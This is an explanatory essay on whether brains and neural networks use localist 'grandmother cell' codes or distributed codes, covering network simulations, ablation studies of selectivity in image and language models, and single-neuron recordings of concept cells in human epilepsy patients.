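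Some evidence suggests that the cortex can learn fast. Merhav, Karni and Gilboa (2014) tested a few amnesic patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus. The patients learned invented names for unfamiliar pictures in as few as three trials and still showed the learning the next day. But if they learned a second name for the same picture five minutes after the first, they retained neither. Page counts the speed as evidence for localist coding. The interference looks more like an effect of shared weights, although a distributed network should at least have kept the second name.

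### What a few recorded cells can rule out

Researchers who dismissed localist models usually did so because recordings from monkeys seemed to contradict them. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) recorded 14 face-selective neurons while monkeys looked at 20 faces. They estimated that $N$ neurons can distinguish about $3 \times 2^{0.4N}$ faces with 50 per cent accuracy. They reasoned that with grandmother cells the number of faces would be proportional to $N$, so the exponential growth meant that the code was "truly distributed".

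Page tested this reasoning on a network he knew was localist. He took 110 photographs of about 16 people with seven expressions each, reduced every photograph to 50 numbers, and gave each photograph its own unit. A unit's input was highest for its own photograph and fell as the photograph shown became more distant from it. Even with some noise added, the network identified all 110 photographs. Page then analysed up to 14 of its units the way Abbott and colleagues had analysed neurons, always leaving out the unit for the photograph shown.

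The number of distinguishable faces again grew exponentially, somewhere between $9 \times 2^{0.24N}$ and $6.5 \times 2^{0.42N}$. For 100 cells, these formulas give between 150 million and more than $10^{13}$ faces, although the network had units for only 110. Each unit provided 0.23 to 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 for the monkey neurons. Sparseness also failed to identify the network as localist, because its average *a* was 0.85, and Rolls and Treves take values above about 0.60 to indicate a very distributed code.

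This is because a unit for your great-aunt responds more to your grandmother than to a wrestler who looks like neither of them, so its activity helps to tell your grandmother from the wrestler even though it stands for neither. Page's result depends on his weak definition of localist coding. If representing a face means carrying information about it, each of his units helps to represent many faces. The network counts as localist because it identifies a face by whichever unit first reaches a criterion, a step that an experimenter with 14 electrodes can't see.

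This makes localist codes hard to refute, and Page accepts that it also makes them hard to confirm. His favourite positive evidence is a 1994 experiment by Sakai, Naya and Miyashita, who trained monkeys to associate pairs of visual patterns. Some cells responded most strongly to both patterns of a pair, and responded less when the experimenters altered the patterns slightly. A localist would predict this tuning centred on learned patterns. But the experiment doesn't show that each cell was tuned to only one pair, since the same cell might also have had a peak response to other patterns.

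### Responding to a thing and coding for it

Bowers brought the argument to neuroscientists in 2009 with a long review, *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells*. He collected reports of highly selective neurons and argued that they fit localist models better than distributed ones. He wrote that a localist neuron could respond to several things, provided that it *coded* for only one. Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 that he hadn't defined "codes for". The most sensible reading they could find was that the phrase refers to where the network stores its knowledge. In the reading model, if you delete the unit for "time", the model no longer recognises TIME as a word, regardless of how active the other units were when it appeared.

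Knowledge in this sense lies in the connections, whereas electrodes record activity. Distributed activity can come from either localist or distributed knowledge, so the recordings Bowers collected can't show which kind produced it. In one of these studies, Young and Yamane tested 850 temporal-lobe neurons with 27 faces and found one that responded strongly to a single face and weakly to another. A localist would say that the remaining neurons stand for faces outside the set, but the selective neuron might also respond to faces outside the set. This objection still stands, and together with Page's simulation it means that neither narrow nor broad tuning in a small sample can show whether the coding is localist or distributed.

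Plaut and McClelland also objected to how Bowers had divided distributed codes into dense, coarse and sparse types. They replaced these with two separate dimensions, sparsity and perplexity. Perplexity is the degree to which one unit responds to unrelated things. A unit with high perplexity is "multiplex", which is close to what people who study artificial networks now call polysemantic.

| | Each unit responds to similar things | Each unit responds to unrelated things |
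|---|---|---|
| Many units active | Bowers's "coarse" coding | Bowers's "dense" coding |
| Few units active | no name in Bowers's scheme | Bowers's "sparse" coding |

Cells in the rodent hippocampus show why the number of units active at once should be treated separately from whether each unit responds to similar things. Few of these cells are active at a time, yet one cell can fire in entirely different places in two very similar environments. The word units of the reading model roughly fit the combination that Bowers left unnamed, because few are active once they have finished competing, and each responds to words that look alike.

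Bowers had treated dense, multiplex codes as a core claim of the distributed approach, so selective neurons counted against it. Plaut and McClelland deny that it makes any such claim. They hold that a network may learn any of the codes in the table, depending on its task. This answers Bowers, but if the approach is compatible with every degree of selectivity, recordings of unselective neurons can't support it either. Its defenders had also accused Page of excessive flexibility, and the same charge can now be made against them. The approach can still predict which tasks produce which codes, a question Bowers later studied with his own simulations.

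### What counts as one thing

Plaut and McClelland thought the hardest objection for localists to answer was about which things get units. A unit for a grandmother is easy to accept, but they also ask about one of the tulips on McClelland's dining table and the piece of toast they imagine Bowers had for breakfast on 28 February 2009. Bowers met that piece of toast only once, so he must have recognised it through his experience of other toast. A localist can have a unit for toast in general, but toast varies in its bread, degree of toasting and spread, and any of these might matter on some occasion. Wherever the localist stops adding units, some useful distinction goes unrepresented.

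The problem also affects networks that create localist units through learning. These usually have a "vigilance" setting, which determines how far an input can differ from a unit's stored pattern before the network assigns a new unit. Plaut and McClelland had asked in their earlier paper whether a reader who sees the misspelling ANTARTICA needs a new unit for it. Storing every encounter separately avoids this decision. But recognising a new piece of toast then depends on many stored examples at once, which Plaut and McClelland do not consider localist at all.

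Bowers answered that McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise one unit for tulips is enough, and the particular tulip's appearance could come from the neurons active at all the earlier levels of the visual system.

So localists don't need a unit for every tulip, just as they don't need one for every face. But Bowers's answer doesn't include a way to decide where one familiar category ends and the next begins, and it relies on a distributed code for the details of each tulip. Page could accept that reliance, since he never excluded distributed layers. The localist claim is then only that each familiar thing has a unit somewhere above those layers.

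In *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, Coltheart counts both units for individuals and units for whole categories as local representations, although he has denied that category units are grandmother cells. Whatever these units are called, a modeller still has to decide which categories get one.

### Are there enough neurons?

An older objection is that localist codes waste neurons, because $N$ on-off units can form $2^N$ patterns but provide only $N$ dedicated cells. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (2006), reply that the number of possible patterns is the wrong measure. A network can easily display a pattern, but remembering what it means takes storage in the synapses, the connections between neurons.

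They estimate that a synapse stores about one bit, after a generous allowance for redundancy, and that a neuron has about 10,000 synapses. If you know $R$ people and remember $A$ bits about each, then under any code you need at least

$$\frac{R \times A}{10{,}000}$$

neurons to carry the synapses. For 5,000 people and 10,000 bits each, that is 5,000 neurons, or one per person. Giving each person a dedicated cell then costs nothing extra. If you remembered only 100 bits about each person, 50 neurons would carry the synapses and 5,000 dedicated cells would be a hundredfold waste. Plaut and McClelland's claim that sparse distributed codes scale far better than localist ones may therefore hold for thin memories and fail for rich ones.

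Collins and Jin also compare two working designs. In a distributed memory by John Hopfield, 1,000 neurons represent people by 50 properties with 20 possible values each, so 50 neurons are active for each person. With just under a million on-off synapses, its recall gets noticeably worse at about 250 people. The localist design, by Baum, Moody and Wilczek, uses the same 1,000 neurons for input and output and adds one memory cell per person. With 500 memory cells of 2,000 synapses each, it stores 500 people using a million synapses, but it needs 50 per cent more neurons than Hopfield's design.

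The localist design can complete patterns too. A memory cell shares all 50 active inputs with its own person and on average 2.5 with a stranger. A quarter of the right description still gives it 12.5, so with a threshold in between it fires and turns on the rest of the description. (Neither network is close to the theoretical limit. At 216 bits per person, they store roughly 54,000 and 108,000 bits in their million synapses.)

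Redundant copies needn't use up the brain's neurons either. Representing each of 5,000 people with 18,000 cells, the number in Lettvin's joke, would take 90 million neurons, or about 0.1 per cent of the brain's 100 billion. But Collins and Jin don't extend this argument to the input. Just 100 on-off neurons can form about $10^{30}$ patterns, and a person may encounter any of them for the first time. No brain could have a dedicated cell for each pattern, so the memory cells have to read from a distributed code.

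## When do trained networks learn selective units?

Plaut and McClelland wanted modellers to let networks learn their own codes. Bowers did this by training the kind of network Plaut and McClelland favour on a task where he expected distributed codes to fail.

### Two patterns in the same units

Two distributed patterns can become impossible to separate when they are active in the same units at once. Christoph von der Malsburg called this the superposition catastrophe in 1986. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) illustrates it with an older example from Frank Rosenblatt, in which four units stand for a triangle, a square, the top of the visual field and the bottom.

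| | Triangle | Square | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle at the top | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Square at the bottom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Both of these* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle at the bottom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Square at the top | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Both of these* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each shape on its own has a distinct pattern, but the two scenes activate the same four units, just as two pairs of coloured shapes do in Thorpe's semi-local code. A unit for each combination of shape and position would again distinguish the scenes. Rosenblatt's units are already localist for shapes and for positions, so dedicated units help only if they represent the right features or combinations.

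This problem seems to arise constantly in short-term memory, because someone who repeats a list has to hold several items at once. In 2006 Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut built a network that appeared to manage this with distributed codes. It received a list of letters one at a time and then reproduced them in order. It had 200 hidden units between its input and output, with recurrent connections, so their activity at each step also depended on their activity at the previous step. The network therefore stored all the letters of a list in the same units. Botvinick and Plaut agreed that the resulting blends were ambiguous, but argued that the network had learned which sequences were likely and picked the most likely one that fitted the blend.

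Bowers and two colleagues replied in 2009 that this strategy should fail for anything new, whereas people can easily repeat something new, such as "blip, blap". They trained a similar network on 25 letters, each coded as a pattern over several input units. It recalled more than half of the lists of six familiar letters, but almost none of the lists that contained a new letter. Botvinick and Plaut then trained a network on 999 of 1,000 possible syllables, and it could recall the thousandth. This result answered the objection but did not show what kind of code the network had learned.

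### Lists of invented words

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) examined the hidden units of a network that read a list of short invented words and then had to turn on the output units for all of them, in any order. They scored a hidden unit for a letter by taking its lowest activity for any word containing the letter and subtracting its highest activity for any word without it. They called a unit localist if the score exceeded 0.5 (or fell below −0.5, for a unit that switches off for its letter).

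According to Martin, networks trained on 300 words had no localist letter units when given one word at a time, about six when given lists of three words, and 28 when given lists of five or seven. Networks trained on only 30 words instead formed units for whole words, covering an average of 21 of the 30 in the hardest condition. This looks like good evidence that superposition drives selectivity, although the network trained on lists of seven from the 300-word vocabulary recalled only about 20 per cent of them.

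In a follow-up paper, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues returned to Botvinick and Plaut's task of recalling lists in order. Ten opening consonants, ten vowels and ten closing consonants made 1,000 possible words. The input and output layers each had one unit for each of these 30 letters, and the hidden layer had 200 units. The researchers trained the network on 30 or 300 of the words, in lists of up to nine, until it recalled half of all lists of six familiar words. This took 3 million trials with 30 words and 15 million with 300. For comparison, they trained the same network on the same words one at a time.

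| Training | Recall of novel words | Units scoring above 0.5 for a letter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | 81% | 0 |
| 300 words, one at a time | 100% | 0 |
| 30 words, in lists | failed almost completely | 0 |
| 300 words, in lists | nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

The network that learned 30 words one at a time could handle most novel words, so a small vocabulary alone doesn't explain the failure with lists. Bowers and colleagues think the network trained on lists of those words dealt with blends by guessing familiar words, as Botvinick and Plaut had proposed. With 300 words, too many combinations fit each blend for guessing to work, and the network had to learn units for letters. It could then recall novel words because it was no longer biased towards familiar ones.

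Two further checks support these findings. The first made the single-word task harder by cutting the hidden layer to as few as ten units. This raised the training needed to 10 million trials, but no unit exceeded 0.5, the criterion for a localist unit. The second check was to rebuild the earlier networks. Botvinick and Plaut's original network and the one that failed on new letters had no localist units, so the original remains an example of distributed codes holding several familiar items. The network that recalled the thousandth syllable was the counterexample to Bowers's argument, but it contained the localist units he had predicted, 18 among its 75 hidden units.

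Selectivity changed much more than sparseness in these simulations. A typical word strongly activated 20 per cent of the hidden units after training on lists from the small vocabulary and 14 per cent after training on lists from the large one. A physiologist who measured only how many units respond to each word would have missed most of the difference between training on the small vocabulary and training on the large one.

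### Removing the letter units

If a unit stands for the letter "k", removing it should cause errors on words with a "k" but not on other words. Bowers and colleagues tested this by removing each of the 33 units that scored above 0.1 or below −0.1. For the 29 units that switched on for their letter, removing just one unit out of 200 caused errors on an average of 25 per cent of the words with that letter and on about 1 per cent or fewer of the others.

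But removing the more selective units did less damage on average. Removing the 14 units that scored above 0.5 caused an average of 16 per cent errors on their letters, compared with 33 per cent for the 15 less selective units. Removing a unit that scored 0.99 for "i" had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.42 caused failure on every word containing "i". Some selective units had duplicates, which explains part of this, but the "x" unit had none and removing it also did no harm. Bowers and colleagues concluded that the network probably also had a distributed code for "x". Martin goes further and takes the partial losses as evidence that the selective units were always part of distributed codes.

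Letter units also can't fully solve the superposition catastrophe. If the units for "b", "a", "n", "h", "o" and "t" are all active, the list could be "ban, hot" or "bat, hon", just as Rosenblatt's four units could represent either of two scenes. The network must store which letters belong together, and in which order, somewhere else. Its code is localist for letters but distributed for words and lists.

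Martin, who like Bowers worked at Bristol, then failed to replicate the 2014 result. He trained 40 networks on the same free-recall task, with similar accuracy. None had a unit above 0.5, and list length made no difference. Bowers had reported more selective units with a larger vocabulary, but Martin found fewer. When the networks had 30 words to learn, about 25 to 30 units separated the words containing a particular letter from those without it. With 300 words, at most one unit did on average. Training with larger starting weights, as in the original study, made list length matter more, but the smaller vocabulary still produced more selective units. When Martin also copied the original training algorithm, his networks learned nothing.

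Martin found that large starting weights produce more selective units even before training, so the original result may depend partly on the starting weights in Bowers's networks. Martin didn't repeat the experiment on recall in order, which leaves the finding about novel words untested. Still, his networks held lists of words without localist units, so a network doesn't have to learn such units to avoid the superposition catastrophe.

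### Selective units without superposition

Networks can also learn selective units when each input contains only one item. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort 500 patterns into ten classes. Patterns in the same class shared a block of bits and were otherwise random. A hidden unit counted as a local code if its activations for one class were all higher, or all lower, than its activations for all other patterns, with a gap of more than 0.05.

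Up to about 10 per cent of the hidden units usually met this criterion. The shared block was essential, since the selective units disappeared once the experimenters switched off around 40 per cent of its bits at random. Networks with one output unit per class had very few selective hidden units, perhaps because the output layer already provided a localist code.

Adding noise through dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step, had the opposite effect. The standard network had 18 selective units on average without dropout, 21 with half the units off and 74 with 90 per cent off. Gale and colleagues suggest this is because, with 20 per cent dropout, a code spread over all units loses a fifth of its information at every step, while a dedicated unit is intact four times out of five and can have duplicates. Their explanation reverses the usual argument that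 distributed codes survive damage better.

Martin later varied how much the members of a class resembled each other and how much they resembled members of other classes. Across ten classes, the difference between these two similarities had a rank correlation of 0.99 with average selectivity. Selective units therefore seem to appear when the input makes a class easy to pick out. But they weren't necessary for good performance, since one of his small networks classified everything correctly even though four of its ten classes were not the preferred class of any unit.

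### Does the network need them?

Around 2018, researchers working on image classifiers took up the same question for a practical reason. Many were trying to understand these networks by looking for units that responded to dogs, faces or other recognisable things, and wanted to know whether such units mattered. Their studies are now dated, because the networks were tiny by current standards, but they established how to test this.

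Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its mean activity for its preferred class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activity over all other classes. They then ablated the units one by one, fixing each at zero and measuring how much worse the network became. (In their larger networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, which is a set of elements that look for the same pattern at different places in the image.)

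In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Removing selective units from a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photographs also did no more damage than removing other units. Networks forced to memorise random labels depended more on single units than networks that learned real categories. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales the activity of units, made networks less dependent on single units and made the units less selective.

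This result needs qualifying, because overall accuracy can hide the loss of one class. If a network distinguishes 1,000 classes equally well, removing a unit that is indispensable for one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore examined each class separately. They confirmed that removing a unit does little damage on average, but found that its selectivity predicted its importance for particular classes reasonably well.

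Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, found a weaker version of this effect. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss of accuracy its removal caused for any class had a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. In Martin's own ablations, the class a unit was most selective for was rarely the one most impaired by its removal.

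Ablating one unit also can't reveal a function that other units duplicate. Martin describes an example from a network trained to predict the next character in product reviews. One of its 4,096 units was enough to tell positive from negative reviews with about 92 per cent accuracy, and setting it high or low made the network write positive or negative reviews. But in a replication, removing that unit barely reduced accuracy. Even after the experimenters removed 4,000 units, starting with the most informative, the remaining hundred or so carried about as much information about sentiment as the single unit had.

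Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, blame such duplication for some of the conflicting results. They add that ablation only tests whether a trained network uses its selective units, not whether it had to learn them. They instead added a penalty for class selectivity to the training loss. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks don't need class selectivity, and learning it can sometimes impair them. This is stronger evidence than ablation, but it concerns whole classes such as "dog", and a network could still need units selective for fur or ears.

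The answer also depends on how you measure selectivity. Take a unit that is equally active for cats and dogs and silent for eight other classes. Morcos's index is 0.8 for this unit, because it averages the activity for dogs with eight zeros, while Bowers's measure is zero for both cats and dogs. Martin found units that scored 0.90 on a measure based on information and zero on Bowers's. He concluded that commonly used measures bunch units together at the bottom or the top of the scale. A claim that a network has many or few selective units therefore means little without the measure and the threshold.

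### Selectivity as networks grow

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues found that selectivity changes with a network's size, so we can learn little about current networks from the ones in these studies. They compared language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and vision models with 80 million to 5 billion. The language models contain roughly 40,000 to 2 million units of the kind they studied.

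Their method starts from units that recur in separately trained models, which they call Rosetta Neurons:

1. Give two models of similar size the same text or images. For language they used about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and for vision 50,000 generated images.
2. Compute the correlation between the activity of every unit in one model and every unit in the other.
3. Keep a pair only if each unit is the other's best match.

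The number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the number of units, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of the units falls to about 40 per cent of what it was. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting points, the smallest models had 517 Rosetta Neurons among 3,072 units, or 17 per cent, and the largest had 5,178 among 98,304, or 5 per cent. Untrained networks showed no such trend, and neither did trained ones when the researchers shuffled the inputs of one model.

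Rosetta Neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the other units did not. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a unit's output weights strongly favoured a few words over the rest of the vocabulary. This score rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each unit most and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. The share of units with such a feature rose for Rosetta Neurons and fell for the rest. Both measures are proxies, as they acknowledge, but a third measure based on the distribution of each unit's activity gave a similar split in both kinds of model.

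They explain the split as a problem of allocating limited capacity. Rank the features by importance, with the feature of rank $r$ worth $r^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ be how cleanly the best single unit isolates that feature, as a ratio of signal to interference. If making a feature cleaner has diminishing returns and the total of all $s_r$ can grow only in proportion to the number of units $N$, the best allocation is

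$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

with $r_0$ growing as $N^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 2$, a network four times as large isolates twice as many features and makes the most important ones about four times as clean. The remaining features share units. The model fits the observed exponents if $\beta$ lies between about 1.4 and 2, but it assumes that networks allocate capacity in the best way and doesn't derive this from how they learn.

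The researchers removed the Rosetta Neurons from only one model, a small Pythia. Switching off these 2,672 of its 36,864 units made its text predictions much worse than switching off the same number of other units from the same layers. This is compatible with the findings of Morcos and colleagues, who removed units one at a time and chose them by class selectivity. It suggests that correlations over all units mix a small population of selective, shared units with a much larger population that behaves differently, and that the mixture changes with model size.

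The result is only partly encouraging for localists. Gale and colleagues found that the number of selective units peaked at around 1,000 hidden units and then fell, and suggested that large networks have so much capacity that they don't need local codes. In the 2026 study, the number of Rosetta Neurons kept rising up to 2 million units. The difference may be due to the task, since language offers far more to represent than ten classes do. But most units in large models are not Rosetta Neurons, and that majority grows as models get larger.

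Even a very selective Rosetta Neuron need not be localist. One unit in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters picked out JavaScript almost perfectly from code in six programming languages, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random choice scores 0.06. Another unit that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript, but had no counterpart in the other model, scored 0.09. The first unit clearly carries information about whether code is JavaScript, but the network may not need that unit. The sentiment unit carried its information just as clearly, and its network could do without it.

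## Are there grandmother cells in the human brain?

Physiologists can record single neurons in a living person only when the patient needs electrodes in the brain for medical reasons, usually epilepsy. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of patients with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start, but if scans and scalp recordings don't show where that is, they implant thin probes and wait for seizures, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Each probe can also carry eight wires, 40 micrometres wide, that stick out a few millimetres beyond its tip and pick up spikes from nearby neurons. During the wait, patients who agree to take part in the research look at pictures on a laptop.

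Doctors place many of the probes in the medial temporal lobe because some forms of epilepsy start there. This region includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, and it receives input from the last stages of the visual system. Doctors choose the positions on medical grounds alone, so the physiologists can record only from neurons that happen to be near the wires.

Each wire picks up spikes from several neurons at once, and software has to sort the spikes by shape. This sorting matters a lot for very selective cells. In one 16-minute recording of 17,439 spikes, a neuron that fired selectively to a picture of the Taj Mahal produced only 1 per cent of them, and its response didn't show up until the researchers had sorted the spikes. When the software can't separate a group of neurons, physiologists count the group as one "multi-unit".

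### The Jennifer Aniston cell

In early recordings of this kind, one unit responded only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton, and another only to pictures of the Beatles. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) searched systematically for such units in eight patients. In a morning session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some they had chosen after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained a face.

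The researchers then identified the pictures that had made at least one unit respond. In a second session, they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures, mixed with single pictures of others. They counted a unit as responding to a picture if its median spike count from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared was at least two spikes and was also more than five standard deviations above its baseline.

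Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and each of those responded on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. The best-known unit, in one patient's left hippocampus, was almost silent before the pictures appeared. It responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, with an average of almost five spikes, and weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including some of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt.

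To test whether a unit responded to a person rather than to particular pictures, the researchers compared its responses to all the pictures of that person with its responses to all the others. For the Aniston unit, their measure is equivalent to the probability that a randomly chosen picture of her produced more spikes than a randomly chosen other picture, counting ties as half. A unit that responds to a random assortment of pictures scores about 0.5, and the Aniston unit scored 1.00. They then repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of seven pictures. A unit passed only if the real set scored higher than all 99.

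Fifty-one units passed, or 39 per cent of the responsive units and 5 per cent of all units. Thirty-eight of them responded to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to food. Researchers now use the term concept cells for neurons like these in the human medial temporal lobe, which fire in response to very different presentations of one person, place or object and to few other things tested.

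Some units also responded to names. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. Eight of the 132 responsive units responded to a person or object and to its written name, but to no other names. Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient thought both buildings were the opera house.

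Quian Quiroga's group then added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). They found neurons that responded to the same person in pictures, text and sound. This invariance increased along the processing stages of the medial temporal lobe, and the responses could form within a day or two. Roy quotes the example of a hippocampal neuron that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and less strongly to Whoopi Goldberg. More recently, *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* reported a neuron in the amygdala that responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word.

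It is hard to see how a simple visual feature could explain responses to both a face and a name, although the case is weaker for units tested only with pictures. But Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found grandmother cells, for three reasons. Eight of their 51 units responded to two different people or things. In half an hour, they could test only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. And they had found pictures that triggered responses at all, whereas if each cell responded to only one person or thing, they should almost always have missed it with so few pictures.

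### What 100 pictures can miss

Suppose a cell responds to 0.5 per cent of the things a person knows, and you show the person 100 of them at random. The probability that the cell responds to none is $0.995^{100}$, or 61 per cent, so the probability that it responds to at least one is 39 per cent. The probability that it responds to exactly one is $100 \times 0.005 \times 0.995^{99}$, or 30 per cent. If the cell responds at all, the chance that it responds to only one thing is therefore 30/39, or 77 per cent. You would probably conclude that you had found a cell for one thing, although if the person knows 10,000 things, the cell responds to 50 of them.

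The same calculation for other cells gives the following.

| Share of all things the cell responds to | Number out of 10,000 | Chance of responding to at least one of 100 | Chance that it is exactly one, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 39% | 77% |
| 2.6% | 260 | 93% | 21% |

Showing more pictures of Aniston tests whether the cell's response generalises across views of her, but not whether the cell also responds to any of the thousands of people and things that the experimenters didn't show.

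Still, researchers can estimate the typical share from many cells, even if they can't from a single cell. In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues did this in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, using 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. They called the share "sparseness", although for a single unit the rest of this discussion calls it selectivity. They assumed that a unit either responds to a thing or doesn't, that units respond independently of each other, and that all units have the same share. They started by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each value given the responses in a session.

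The average estimate was 0.54 per cent, and they concluded that the true value probably lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent. At 0.54 per cent, a typical picture activates some 5 million of the region's roughly one billion neurons. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

Lowering the threshold for a response from five standard deviations to three raises the estimate to 1.2 per cent. The estimate would also be too low if some of the unresponsive units have nothing to do with recognising things, but leaving out half of the unresponsive units only raises it to 0.9 per cent. Waydo and colleagues worried more that the estimate was too high, because they had shown familiar things, which may evoke more responses, and because recordings miss neurons that never fire. They also considered that the cells might signal which things a person has encountered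 recently. In that case, each cell might respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is tracking.

One of their checks supported the model less well than they suggested. For an average session of 42 units and 88 pictures, a share of 0.54 per cent predicts about 16 responsive units and 18 pictures that evoke a response. The real sessions averaged 8 responsive units and 16 such pictures. The number of pictures was close to the prediction, but only half as many units responded, so each must have responded to more pictures than the model allows.

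### Two kinds of cell

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, traced this kind of mismatch to the assumption that all units respond to the same share of pictures. They used a later set of recordings, in which patients had seen about 97 pictures, and counted how many units responded to none, one, two and so on. The table compares the counts for 1,194 units in the hippocampus with those from the two models they fitted.

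| Pictures the unit responded to | Units recorded | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

With one population, the best fit has each unit responding to 0.26 per cent of things, which predicts too few units that respond to no pictures and almost none that respond to three or more. Adding a population of silent units improves the fit but still predicts too few units that respond to exactly one picture. In the model that works, 6 per cent of units respond to 2.6 per cent of things and the other 94 per cent respond to only 0.1 per cent. This model fits well in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, less well in the amygdala, and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex.

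According to the model, about 99 of the 113 units that responded to exactly one picture, and so look like grandmother cells, belong to the nearly silent population. A typical one would respond to about 10 of 10,000 known things rather than 50. However, the two populations need not be different types of neuron. Magyar and Collins point out that a cell almost silent for celebrities and landmarks might respond to many tunes.

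They think even the nearly silent cells respond too often for a strictly localist code. After allowing for multi-units, the share of pictures each one responds to is about 0.06 per cent. If a person stores a million concepts, counting individual memories, a cell for one concept should respond to one thing in a million, which is 600 times less often. But this assumes that each picture activates only one concept. If a picture of Aniston activated 600 stored memories, a cell for just one memory could respond as often as the measured cells do. Six hundred seems like a lot of memories for a picture shown for one second, though a smaller number would still make the difference smaller.

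There may be around ten times as many neurons near a wire as physiologists identify. Including the undetected ones would lower the estimated share of things that a cell in the nearly silent population responds to from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, or one thing in 10,000. That would fit grandmother cells, but it is only an average. The average would be the same if nine-tenths of the cells never responded to anything and the rest responded to ten things each.

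These figures are far below the *a* of about 0.33 that Rolls reports for monkeys, partly because the measures differ. Suppose a cell fires at 0 spikes per second to 500 pictures, at 2 to another 500, and at 20 to one more. If you count only responses above 10 spikes per second, it responds to 0.1 per cent of the pictures. The Treves-Rolls formula gives 0.43, almost entirely because of the variation between 0 and 2. Magyar and Collins consider that misleading. They may be right, but only if the cells downstream ignore the weak responses, and the recordings don't show whether they do.

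### Is the hit rate too high?

Thorpe, a vision scientist, argues in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* that the recordings seem to show grandmother cells, except that the hit rate seems too high. If each cell stood for one of 10,000 things, about 12 of the 1,194 units recorded in the hippocampus should have responded to the 97 pictures, but 175 did. Having many copies of each cell doesn't explain this, because the cells for everything not pictured would be copied too, and would still make up most of the sample.

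A localist could reply that the brain doesn't allocate cells equally. The researchers picked people and places that the patients knew well, and cells in this region respond more to personally relevant pictures. But the 97 things would need about 15 times their equal share of cells. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, a 2019 study of 25 patients, also found a high hit rate using ten pictures of objects from each of ten categories. Of 4,917 units, 785 responded to at least one of the 100 pictures, so fame can't be the whole explanation, although some of those units may have stood for a category.

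Thorpe suggests that the cortex that sends input to the hippocampus may contain both highly distributed and highly localist codes. He proposes that localist codes have an advantage because a cell that becomes very selective may almost stop firing spontaneously, which could let a visual memory last for decades without reactivation.

The Oprah Winfrey neuron could still be a grandmother cell by Bowers's definition, since a threshold could separate its response to Winfrey from its weaker response to Whoopi Goldberg.

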